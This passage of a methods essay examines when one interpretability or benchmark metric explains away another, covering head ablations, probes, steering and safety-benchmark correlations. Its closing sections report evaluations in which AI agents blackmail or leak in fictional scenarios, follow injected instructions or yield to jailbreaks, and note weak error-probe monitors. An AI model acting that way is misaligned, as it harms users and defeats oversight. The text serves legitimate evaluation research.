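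To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average across the task prompts, so that it no longer carried information about any particular prompt. They then measured how often the model answered a new query correctly after seeing ten worked examples, using 19 tasks that they had not used to compute the function-vector scores. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and compared the results with those from ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads.

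In the first round, they chose heads by one score alone. Ablating either kind of head did more damage than ablating random heads, and ablating function-vector heads did more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. The two effects converged as they ablated more heads. Because the scores are correlated, the two lists also shared more heads as they grew, so this round alone could not establish that both kinds of head matter.

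In the second round, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when ablating induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The gap between the two effects widened with model size, and in the smallest model they were similar. The results were also similar when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros or with the output of another head.

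Ablating the induction heads also removed whatever they would have contributed to the spared function-vector heads, which still received their other usual inputs from earlier layers. If induction heads mattered mainly because they supplied the function-vector heads, accuracy should have fallen. It barely fell in the larger models, so there is little sign of an indirect effect through the function-vector heads either.

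Earlier researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than random ablation. The claim that the function-vector score explains away the induction score therefore doesn't extend from accuracy to this measure.

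The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures how an intervention changes the model's answers, whereas the induction score only measures where a head attends. This makes the function-vector score closer to the outcome by construction, and testing on separate tasks doesn't remove that advantage.

Sabry and Belz report results that seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's. They ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer of models trained on ordinary text, with up to a billion parameters, and accuracy on similar tasks fell by 15% to 23% relative to the intact model. Ablating random heads changed accuracy by between −4% and +17%. But Sabry and Belz did not spare function-vector heads, so the closest comparison is with Yin and Steinhardt's first round, where induction heads also appeared to matter. Sabry and Belz's models are also small enough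 that induction heads may still have had some effect of their own.

Exclusion becomes harder as the correlation rises. In a model with 1,024 heads, a correlation of 0.94 would leave only about 7 of the top 20 on each list, and ablating more would require using heads with weaker scores. Like unique variance, exclusion gives neither metric credit for what they share.

### What happened during training

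Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training, using eight saved versions of each of seven models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Accuracy on tasks with worked examples began to improve around when induction heads appeared and kept improving throughout training.

Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, which then declined. No head changed from a high function-vector score to a high induction score. Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction heads may be an early form of function-vector heads, which models replace once the more effective mechanism develops. Alternatively, some heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention spreads over more tasks. They note that the second explanation fits poorly with the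 harm done by ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores. The first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

If the first explanation is right, induction is a cause of in-context learning during training, even though the finished model hardly depends on it. The claim that induction is explained away would then be true only of the trained model, not of its development. Ablating heads in the finished model cannot test this explanation. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still develop.

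### Breaking the correlation in the training data

Two probes can also correlate because of their training data. If harmful requests in the training set are usually deceptive too, a harm probe can score well by detecting deception, and vice versa, even when the model represents harm and deception separately.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) set the correlation themselves. They wrote a grammar that generated about 383,000 sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then selected training sets in which two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated to a chosen degree. On each set they trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder to read the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The language models stayed the same, so any decline had to come from the training sets.

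Probes tracked the concepts best. They and one type of autoencoder performed fairly steadily until the correlation in the training data reached 0.5, then got worse. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between paired sentences, held up until the correlation reached 1. Mueller and colleagues note that two examples in which the concepts do not vary together are enough in theory to separate them, but most methods needed far more favourable data in practice.

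A team with two probes that correlate at 0.94 can run a simple version of this experiment:

1. Collect or write training prompts in which the two labels are uncorrelated, with equal numbers of harmful and deceptive, harmful and honest, harmless and deceptive, and harmless and honest prompts.
2. Retrain both probes on these prompts.
3. Score a new set with the same balance, and recalculate the correlation.

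If the correlation falls sharply, the original correlation came at least partly from the data. If it stays near 0.94, the model may not separate the properties at that layer, or linear probes may not be able to detect the difference. The result also depends on how natural the prompts are. Mueller and colleagues used sentences that came from templates and varied in only four ways, so the properties could be harder to separate in ordinary text.

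### Choosing cases where the metrics disagree

A team can also look for existing prompts on which A and B give different answers. If both metrics are normally distributed, keeping only the prompts with the largest gaps between standardised A and B lowers the correlation considerably:

| Prompts kept | Correlation of A and B |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94 |
| 16% with the largest gaps | 0.80 |
| 5% with the largest gaps | 0.71 |
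| 1% with the largest gaps | 0.59 |

A team with 100,000 prompts could select 1,000 on which the metrics are only moderately correlated. Selecting prompts by their A and B scores doesn't bias the regression weights as long as the relations are linear and the weights stay in the original units, but selecting them by whether the model refused would.

The selected prompts are most useful when the team also intervenes on them. On prompts where A is high and B is low, the team can ablate the components that A measures and check whether the refusals stop. It can also intervene by editing the prompt, for instance by rewording a request so that B's score rises and A's does not, although the edit may change other properties as well.

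Large gaps between A and B are partly noise. If A and B each have a reliability of 0.97 and their constructs correlate at 0.97, error makes up half of the gap's variance, so the selected gaps will shrink by about half when the team measures them again. The team should select prompts using one run and analyse them using another. If the gaps disappear, A and B probably measure the same construct.

The other drawback is that such prompts are unusual. A model may process a strange request differently from a normal one, and a finding about the 1% of prompts with the largest gaps may not hold for the rest. Joshi and colleagues list this among the common gaps between evidence and claim in interpretability research, because an effect on the tested inputs does not establish a general causal role. Repeating the intervention on a random sample of ordinary prompts partly addresses the problem. If ablating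 A's components prevents refusals in both samples, and ablating B's does so in neither, the finding is probably not specific to the unusual prompts.

### Steering one metric can move the other

Suppose A and B are linear probes, and each scores a prompt by how far its activations extend along one direction. Steering along A's direction also raises B's score, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.94, B's score rises 94% as much as A's, so any change in refusals could be due to either.

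The team can remove the overlap by steering along a different vector:

steering vector = A's direction − cosine × B's direction

This leaves B's score unchanged, but most of A's direction is gone, so the vector has to be 2.9 times as long to raise A by the same amount. Adding a vector that long may move the activations outside their normal range, where the model's behaviour is weak evidence of how it usually works.

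Two directions can be perpendicular, with a cosine of zero, and still give scores that correlate at 0.94 if the activations usually vary along both at once. Because the directions are perpendicular, the team can move A without moving B at that layer, but later layers may still mix the effects.

Mueller and colleagues found a lot of such mixing when they steered one autoencoder feature at a time and used probes on the final layer to measure how much every concept changed. Their selectivity score, which divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others, averaged about 0.3 in nearly every condition. The unintended changes together were therefore roughly three times as large as the intended one, even when the correlation between concepts in the training data was only 0.1. The measures of correlation had not revealed this mixing, since most features appeared to correspond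 to a single concept.

Separate subspaces also did not guarantee separate effects. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the effects of steering each alone, which they interpret as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces. Yet each feature changed several concepts. A team that steers A should therefore rescore B at later layers, even if the original directions were perpendicular. Mueller and colleagues mainly set features to five times their highest normal value, so gentler steering might have fewer side effects.

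### Different vectors can produce the same behaviour

Even if steering along A's direction changes refusals and leaves B alone, the model may not normally use that direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that behaviour alone cannot identify a unique steering vector when the effect of steering is approximately linear:

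change in output ≈ strength × J × steering vector

The matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. If J times a vector is zero, adding that vector to the steering vector doesn't change the output, so many different steering vectors have the same effect.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed the trait scores of the models' text by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible. Vectors they derived by two different methods also had similar effects, although many were close to perpendicular to each other. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54, so the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

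These experiments support a weaker conclusion than the proof. A small difference between two steered outputs could also mean that neither vector did much. In one test, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. The perpendicular vectors also changed the models' raw next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as the steering vectors did, so the outputs were similar on the traits measured but not identical.

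If steering with A and steering with B change behaviour in similar ways, the test can't easily separate the two metrics. A team that steers along A's direction should therefore repeat the test with B's direction and with random vectors of the same length. If they all change refusals equally, the result doesn't favour A. Joshi and colleagues recommend checking whether a vector still works on other kinds of prompt and whether its effects are specific, because a vector that controls a behaviour may combine several concepts.

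### Ablation can trigger compensation

An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because another component may take over. Sabry and Belz saw signs of this in models they trained on extra copied sequences. Ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy by 9% to 15% in the billion-parameter versions of these models, compared with 20% in the version trained only on ordinary text. They think the extra sequences may have created backup heads.

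If B's component has a backup, ablating the component could leave refusals unchanged even though the intact model uses it. The team would then wrongly conclude that A explains B away. Joshi and colleagues note that even when an intervention changes the behaviour, other pathways could produce the same behaviour.

One remedy is to ablate many components at once. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ablated random subsets of a model's layers, including each component with 20% probability, and estimated each one's contribution with a regression. This can reveal components that matter only when their backups are also missing, although a regression without interaction terms gives only their average effect. Yin and Steinhardt ablated up to 20% of heads, which also makes other induction heads less likely to compensate, but the function-vector heads they spared could still do so.

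### When a failed separation is evidence for one mechanism

If nobody can change A without changing B, perhaps there is only one mechanism. This is the best reply to a demand to separate the two metrics, since any attempt should fail if one is a noisy copy of the other.

Teplica and colleagues make this kind of argument about factual accuracy and uncertainty. They trained a probe on a model's last-layer activations to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. They asked whether the same parts of the model produce the answer and the confidence that the probe measures. In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question, then restored the original activations one location at a time. If a single mechanism produces both, each restoration should recover the same fraction of the model's accuracy and of the probe's confidence.

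That prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases. When they ablated one layer component at a time, a similar prediction explained a median of 33% of the variance and beat a baseline with randomly shuffled layers in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that the same components are largely, though not entirely, responsible for both.

The evidence for a shared location is good, but the evidence for a single mechanism is weaker. Each ablation removed an entire attention or feed-forward layer, which could contain two separate mechanisms. Beating shuffled layers is also an easy test to pass. Most importantly, the restoration experiment excluded questions on which the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less, because there was no correct answer to trace. These include questions on which the model was confidently wrong, where accuracy and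 confidence diverge. The remaining questions also included some exceptions. When the answer appeared in the question, as in "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring that word could raise the probe's confidence while lowering the probability of the correct answer.

How much a failure counts depends on how likely the experiment was to succeed if there were two mechanisms:

odds of one mechanism afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of failure with one mechanism / chance of failure with two)

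Suppose an attempt to separate the two metrics fails 95% of the time when both depend on one mechanism. If a crude ablation would also fail 80% of the time when there are two mechanisms, its failure multiplies the odds that there is one mechanism by only about 1.2. If a precise ablation would fail just 10% of the time when there are two, its failure multiplies those odds by 9.5.

The reply is therefore strong only when the team can show that its method works. The team can run the same intervention on two properties known to be separate and check that it separates them. It should include prompts on which A and B disagree, and components small enough that two mechanisms would be unlikely to share them. It should also try many different interventions. If there is one mechanism, each intervention should move A and B in the same proportion, and the team can set in advance how far the proportions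 may differ.

Even then, the result would support the construct claim but not the claim that A's property matters and B's doesn't, because ablating the mechanism would remove the cause of both scores.

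## Two published claims checked step by step

One published claim about an internal metric is that probes for a model's errors mostly measure the model's own confidence. A similar claim about behaviour is that safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. The published tests of both claims omit some of the checks, but their figures are detailed enough to carry out several of the missing ones.

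### Error probes and output confidence

A monitor that reads a model's activations might catch mistakes that don't show in the output. It is only worth building if it adds information beyond output confidence, the probability the model assigns to its most likely next token, which anyone running the model can read directly. In the study of 14 transformers mentioned earlier, two simple controls removed an average of 60.3% of a probe's correlation, and the study concludes that such probes mostly measure output confidence.

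The variables fit the usual scheme. For each token in a set of Wikipedia articles, the researcher recorded:

- A, the model's confidence.
- B, the score from a linear probe on the activations of one layer.
- Y, the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

The researcher trained the probe to predict whether a token's loss was higher than expected from a regression on confidence and activation size. This target already excluded most of the influence of confidence. Even so, on the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after controlling for confidence. A probe trained directly on errors would probably overlap with confidence even more.

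The study compares several controls on three models:

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Activation size | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and activation size | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same two, with a nonlinear model | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
| The same two, plus entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

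This is a weak version of the prediction claim, one of the four things "explained away" can mean. The strict version would require the correlation to fall to zero.

The first check is whether a metric and the outcome are computed from the same quantities. Confidence and loss both come from the same list of probabilities, and whenever the model's top guess is right, the loss is exactly the negative logarithm of the confidence. Confidence therefore predicts loss partly by arithmetic, which gives it an advantage over any probe. It would not have that advantage if the outcome were, say, whether a written answer is true.

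The sample is sounder, because each correlation is across tokens within one model, so differences between models cannot produce it. Tokens from the same document are not independent, but the researcher resampled whole documents for Qwen 2.5 7B to account for this and got a 95% interval of 0.215 to 0.270. The 60.3% fall is an average over 14 models from only six families. GPT-2 124M, the main worked example, had the smallest fall (43.8%).

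### Why a 60% fall is not 60% of the variance

It is tempting to read the 60.3% as the share of the probe's information that comes from confidence. But it is a fall in a correlation, and the corresponding share of variance is larger, for two reasons. Variance goes with the square of a correlation, so a probe that keeps 39.7% of its correlation keeps only 15.8% of the square. The squared partial correlation is also a share of a smaller total, namely the variance in loss that the controls leave unexplained:

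unique variance of B = partial correlation² × (1 − variance explained by the controls)

The table of controls doesn't include confidence's own correlation with loss, but it is possible to try different values. For GPT-2, each value implies a correlation between confidence and the probe, and a share of the probe's explained variance that confidence could account for as well:

| Confidence and loss | Confidence and probe | Common share of what the probe explains |
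|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 94% |

By this measure, "mostly" understates the common share, which is at least 75% for every value that fits the published figures. For a model with the average fall of 60.3%, it is at least 84%.

In the middle column, confidence and the probe probably correlate at around 0.5, far below 0.94, yet confidence accounts for most of what the probe predicts. The variance inflation factor is about 1.3, so collinearity is a minor problem here.

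A full test would also report how much the correlation between confidence and loss falls after controlling for the probe. If that correlation is 0.80, it would fall only to 0.74. This large asymmetry would favour the study's conclusion, although part of it would come from the ingredient that confidence shares with loss.

The study shows how much the order of entry matters. It divides the probe's raw signal among four controls (confidence, entropy, how typical the activations are, and how common the token is) by averaging over all 24 orders. Together they account for about 67% of the signal. Confidence's share ranges from −2% to 26% depending on the order, and entropy's from 5% to 36%. Those ranges are hard to reconcile with the 44% fall that confidence alone produces on GPT-2, so the two calculations probably measure credit differently. Either way, it is safer to say the probe overlaps with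 several features of the output than to credit confidence alone.

There are also small signs of suppression. Controlling for activation size raised the correlation on Pythia 410M from 0.175 to 0.212. On all three models, the partial correlation was higher with the nonlinear control than with the linear one, even though a more flexible control should absorb more. This can happen when the nonlinear control explains more of Y, because the probe's unique variance is then a larger share of what remains. For example, if the linear control explained 64% of the variance in GPT-2's loss and the nonlinear one 70%, the same unique variance would give partial correlations of 0.289 and 0.319. The increase is therefore not evidence that the probe contributes more than it seemed to.

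### Noise in the confidence measure and in the probe

Software computes the top probability exactly, so the number has no random error. It may still be a poor measure of its construct, which here is everything the output shows about the model's uncertainty. For example, a model that gives its top two tokens 50% and 49% gets the same confidence score as one that gives its top token 50% and spreads the rest over thousands of others, although their uncertainty differs.

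An incomplete control can cause false survival, in which B seems to matter only because A is noisy. Suppose again that confidence correlates with loss at 0.80. If about 30% of the variance in the top probability were unrelated to the construct, a probe that measured only the construct would still have a partial correlation of 0.289. This could explain all of GPT-2's surviving correlation.

Adding entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all tokens, as a control lowered GPT-2's partial correlation by a further 27%, Qwen's by 57% and Pythia's by 67%. With entropy included, the controls removed 84% of Qwen's raw correlation instead of 63%. Anyone who can read the top probability from the full output can also compute entropy, so the 60.3% average, which leaves entropy out, probably underestimates how much of the probe's signal the output already provides.

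A stricter control deals with most of this. A model computes its output probabilities from its last layer, so that layer contains all the information in the probabilities. The researcher trained a small neural network on the last layer's activations and controlled for its predictions as well. On GPT-2, this lowered the partial correlation at the best layer from 0.288 to 0.140. The network might have missed some of the information, but making it up to eight times wider made little difference on Qwen 2.5 7B.

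The surviving 0.140 is the best evidence against full explaining away. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the probe's success, because ten probes trained on shuffled labels had an average partial correlation of only 0.014 on GPT-2 before the last-layer control. The result also recurs in other families, with 0.156 for Mistral 7B and 0.144 for Phi-3 Mini. In some models, however, almost nothing survives:

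| Model | After controlling for confidence and activation size | After the last-layer control |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| GPT-2 124M | 0.288 | 0.140 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |

For the last two, confidence and the last layer may completely explain away the probe, but showing this would require an equivalence test. The researcher used one to compare linear and nonlinear probes, but not for this question.

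Noise in the probe matters too. The study reports that 20 probes trained on GPT-2 with different random seeds agreed almost perfectly (0.993), and that the 95% interval for the partial correlation was only 0.001 wide. But all 20 used the same activations, articles and layer, so these results reflect only the error from the probe's random starting point. Resampling documents gave an interval 0.055 wide, though on a different model.

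The training text matters far more. A probe for Qwen 2.5 7B trained on Wikipedia had a partial correlation of 0.255 on Wikipedia and 0.191 on general web text. A probe trained on the web text had a partial correlation of −0.029 on that text. Results also vary more between seeds in some models. For Qwen 2.5 14B, four of seven seeds gave partial correlations near 0.185 and the other three gave about 0.251, so the published average of 0.214 describes neither group.

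### What the surviving signal is worth

A probe with a partial correlation of 0.14 could still be useful if it catches errors that confidence misses. To test this, the researcher used confidence and the probe separately to flag the most suspicious 20% of answers to reading, medical and general-knowledge questions. In seven of nine combinations of model and question set, errors flagged only by the probe made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors.

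Those figures need a baseline, because even a monitor that flags answers at random will catch some errors that confidence misses:

random monitor's extra catches = 0.20 × share of errors that confidence misses

If confidence misses two thirds of the errors, a random monitor catches another 13.3% of all errors. The probe's best result of the seven, 13.4% on medical questions with Qwen 2.5 7B, beats chance only if confidence had already caught at least about a third of the errors. The study has no random baseline for these questions, but it has one for predicting tokens with GPT-2, where the probe caught 14.9% and a random monitor would have caught 13.0%.

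The probe also did poorly on the errors that a monitor most needs to find. When models confidently repeated popular falsehoods, its area under the curve was between 0.50 and 0.57, where 0.50 is chance.

None of this establishes a mechanism, but the study's training records offer a clue. Early in training, Pythia 1.4B had a partial correlation of 0.314, which dropped to 0.113 with the last-layer control. By the end of training, these values had fallen to 0.106 and 0.003, while the model had become much better at predicting text. Either the signal isn't necessary for good prediction, or the model stores the information in a form that the probe can't detect. Removing the probe's direction from the activations and measuring the change in loss would be a first step towards finding out.

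The evidence supports the conclusion that, in all 14 models, confidence and activation size could account for most of the variance in loss that a linear error probe explains on Wikipedia text, but that in several models a small part of the probe's signal remains after every control the study tried.

### The origin of the claim about safety benchmarks

Researchers had long suspected that some AI safety benchmarks reward models simply for being more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this across dozens of benchmarks. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

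1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and standardise each benchmark.
2. Find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differ most. This is each model's capability score, and it captures 70.8% of the variance.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher is safer.

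A selection of the results shows how much the benchmarks differ:

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that judges prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
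| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks capture something close to general capability. For comparison, they note that capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, and that the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams correlate at 0.815. They print their correlations as percentages, which are easy to misread in the same way as the 60.3%. TruthfulQA's "81.2%" is a correlation of 0.812, which means it shares 66% of its variance with capability.

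Ren and colleagues seem to make a construct claim when they say that some safety areas may be a "jangle" for capability, a different name for the same thing. Their practical argument needs only a much weaker claim, that if a benchmark's scores rise whenever developers train a bigger model, a higher score is weak evidence of progress specific to safety. This argument depends on the sign of the correlation as well as its size. WMDP correlates with capability almost as strongly as QuALITY does, but they don't consider it prone to safetywashing, because scaling makes its score worse.

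### Formulas, formats and model families

One of their correlations is higher than 0.94, and its cause is a shared ingredient. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A common metric for it, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.955 on a test of general knowledge. Another, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into two terms. Writing c for a model's confidence and p for its accuracy at that confidence,

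Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

A lower Brier score is better. The first term measures calibration, and its square root is the calibration error. The second term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, whether or not the model is well calibrated. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and so looks better calibrated. Accuracy explains away most of the differences in Brier scores between models, but not the differences in calibration. The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because the model's accuracy stays roughly the same.

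The correlation also depends on the format of the test. When chat models answered the TruthfulQA questions in their own words, the share of true answers correlated with capability at only 0.33, compared with 0.81 for multiple choice. Declining to answer can count as truthful, and the correlation rose to 0.73 when only answers that were also informative were counted. The three parts of another benchmark, HaluEval, had correlations between 0.18 and 0.89. The claim that "truthfulness benchmarks measure capability" is therefore too broad unless it specifies which score is meant.

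Comparing AdvGLUE with GLUE, an ordinary language test, works as a control. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE and adds typing errors and other changes meant to make models answer wrongly. Its correlation with capability was 0.655, compared with 0.617 for the matching parts of GLUE, so the changes evidently did little to make the test measure anything separate from capability.

If the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval for TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 would be about 0.62 to 0.91. But they come from only eight developers, and eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. If we counted each developer as one independent observation, the interval would be 0.25 to 0.96. The models also range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, which raises the correlations. A company choosing between two models of similar size might find that capability predicts their safety scores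 much less well.

These models are also from 2024 or earlier, and such correlations can change. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older robustness tests may have measured something distinct from overall performance in earlier models before becoming nearly indistinguishable from it.

The method's largest gap is that it has no outcome Y. It measures how closely a safety score follows capability, but not whether the rest of the score predicts safe behaviour. A third of TruthfulQA's variance is unrelated to capability, and that third could be noise or what a safety researcher wants to measure.

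### An audit with outside outcomes

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, add the missing outcomes for agents, models that act by using tools. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, with three main safety benchmarks:

- R-Judge asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the material it reads.
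- AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

Metric A is the average of each model's standardised scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. *Safetywashing* lists GPQA as a safety benchmark because GPQA's creators intended it for research on supervising advanced AI, so the same test can be either the metric that explains or the one explained away. Metric B is one of three safety scores: success at simulated customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, or resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

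Before comparing these scores with any outcome, Wang and colleagues found a problem with R-Judge's official score. F1 combines two quantities, the share of unsafe records that a model flags and the share of its flags that are correct. A program that calls every record unsafe gets

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which can tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

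The choice of score also determines whether R-Judge seems to measure capability. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, correlated at 0.16 on the same answers. Specificity's correlation with MMLU had been 0.85 for the first nine models, which shows that a correlation from so few models can be unreliable.

Checking whether the benchmarks agree with each other is a stronger test of the claim that they all measure capability. The scores had split-half reliabilities of at least 0.96, so if AgentHarm and R-Judge's specificity measured the same construct, they should correlate at about 0.97. Across the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks, they correlated at 0.02, and none of R-Judge's other scores correlated more highly with AgentHarm. Each model was run only once on each benchmark, so the reliabilities reflect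 the choice of test items but not variation between runs. That variation would have to be enormous to explain the gap between 0.97 and 0.02. At most one of the two scores, then, can mainly measure general capability.

An early version of this comparison, with seven models, gave a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two kinds of safety. About a quarter of random sets of seven models drawn from the 18 give a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

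### Predicting task success

The next table gives capability's rank correlation with each outcome, then each safety score's partial correlation after controlling for capability. The number of models varies from 19 to 21.

| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, no controls | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
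| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Capability predicts task success across 20 models (p = 0.005), and no safety score adds significantly to it. The largest partial correlation is AgentHarm's −0.23, from 19 models. Someone could summarise this as "capability explains away safety scores", but the interval rules that out. Fisher's transformation works for a partial correlation if the sample size is reduced by one for the control variable:

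standard error = 1/√(19 − 1 − 3) = 0.258

z = −0.234 ± 1.96 × 0.258, or −0.740 to 0.272

Converting back gives an interval from −0.63 to 0.27. Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead and got −0.79 to 0.23. At −0.63, AgentHarm would uniquely explain about 25% of the variance in task success, compared with the 36% that capability explains alone. The data are therefore compatible with AgentHarm adding either nothing or a lot.

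Wang and colleagues calculate that a partial correlation would have to be about 0.62 for a panel of 18 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and say that the null result doesn't establish discriminant validity. An equivalence test with a margin of ±0.20 would need about 210 independent models, which may not exist, to have an 80% chance of success even if the true correlation were zero.

Task success is also the wrong outcome for showing that safety scores are redundant. It measures competence, so once capability is known, a good safety score should do little to improve predictions of task success. If a safety score were just a second noisy measure of capability, it would probably improve those predictions, because two noisy measures usually predict better than one. A null result here, even a precise one, would therefore be mildly encouraging for the safety benchmarks.

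AgentHarm's negative sign may come from how it is scored. Its main score counts an agent as safe whether it refuses a harmful task or tries and fails, so incompetence can raise the score. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the second-lowest GPQA score.

### Which associations remained

AgentHarm's association with jailbreak resistance is the only one of the nine main comparisons that clearly differs from zero. The partial correlation is 0.72 across 19 models (p = 0.0005), and resampling developers gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. False survival is an unlikely explanation, because capability barely correlates with jailbreak resistance in these models (0.08), so controlling for it imperfectly would bias the result very little.

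A better reason for caution is that both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests and both use OpenAI models as graders, so some agreement is unsurprising. In psychometric terms, this agreement is evidence of convergent validity. Shared grading doesn't seem to explain all of it, since replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini gave a correlation of 0.67. Another reason for caution is that two models lack valid AgentHarm scores. The partial correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78 whatever scores Wang and colleagues filled in for them, but in an unfavourable case the interval included zero.

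A model that refuses nearly everything would do well on both tests, so Wang and colleagues also measured how often models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. This refusal rate had a partial correlation of −0.01 with AgentHarm, which counts against indiscriminate refusal as the explanation, though only 17 models were available.

The associations with avoiding blackmail and leaks are much weaker. The partial correlation was 0.37 for R-Judge's specificity and 0.28 for InjecAgent, and neither is significant. R-Judge's figure drops to 0.04 with balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight. A similar estimate for specificity from 18 models, 0.41, fell to 0.23 when five new models brought the total to 25. Wang and colleagues had set 0.30 as their threshold for continuing. They describe all their analyses as exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing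 earlier results.

Capability itself predicted safe behaviour poorly. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 in the original models and −0.16 in a larger set of 40 that included newer ones, and both intervals include zero. Three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 on this outcome. Differences in developers' training methods are a plausible cause, but the models also differ in many other ways. A direct test would add safety training to one model without changing its knowledge scores, then measure which other benchmark scores and outcomes change.

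Together, the two papers support a narrower claim than "safety benchmarks measure capability." Around half of the safety benchmarks tested on chat models in 2024 followed general capability closely enough that a higher score alone was weak evidence of progress on safety. But scores on at least one agent-safety benchmark, AgentHarm, predict resistance to jailbreaks in a way that scores on knowledge tests do not.
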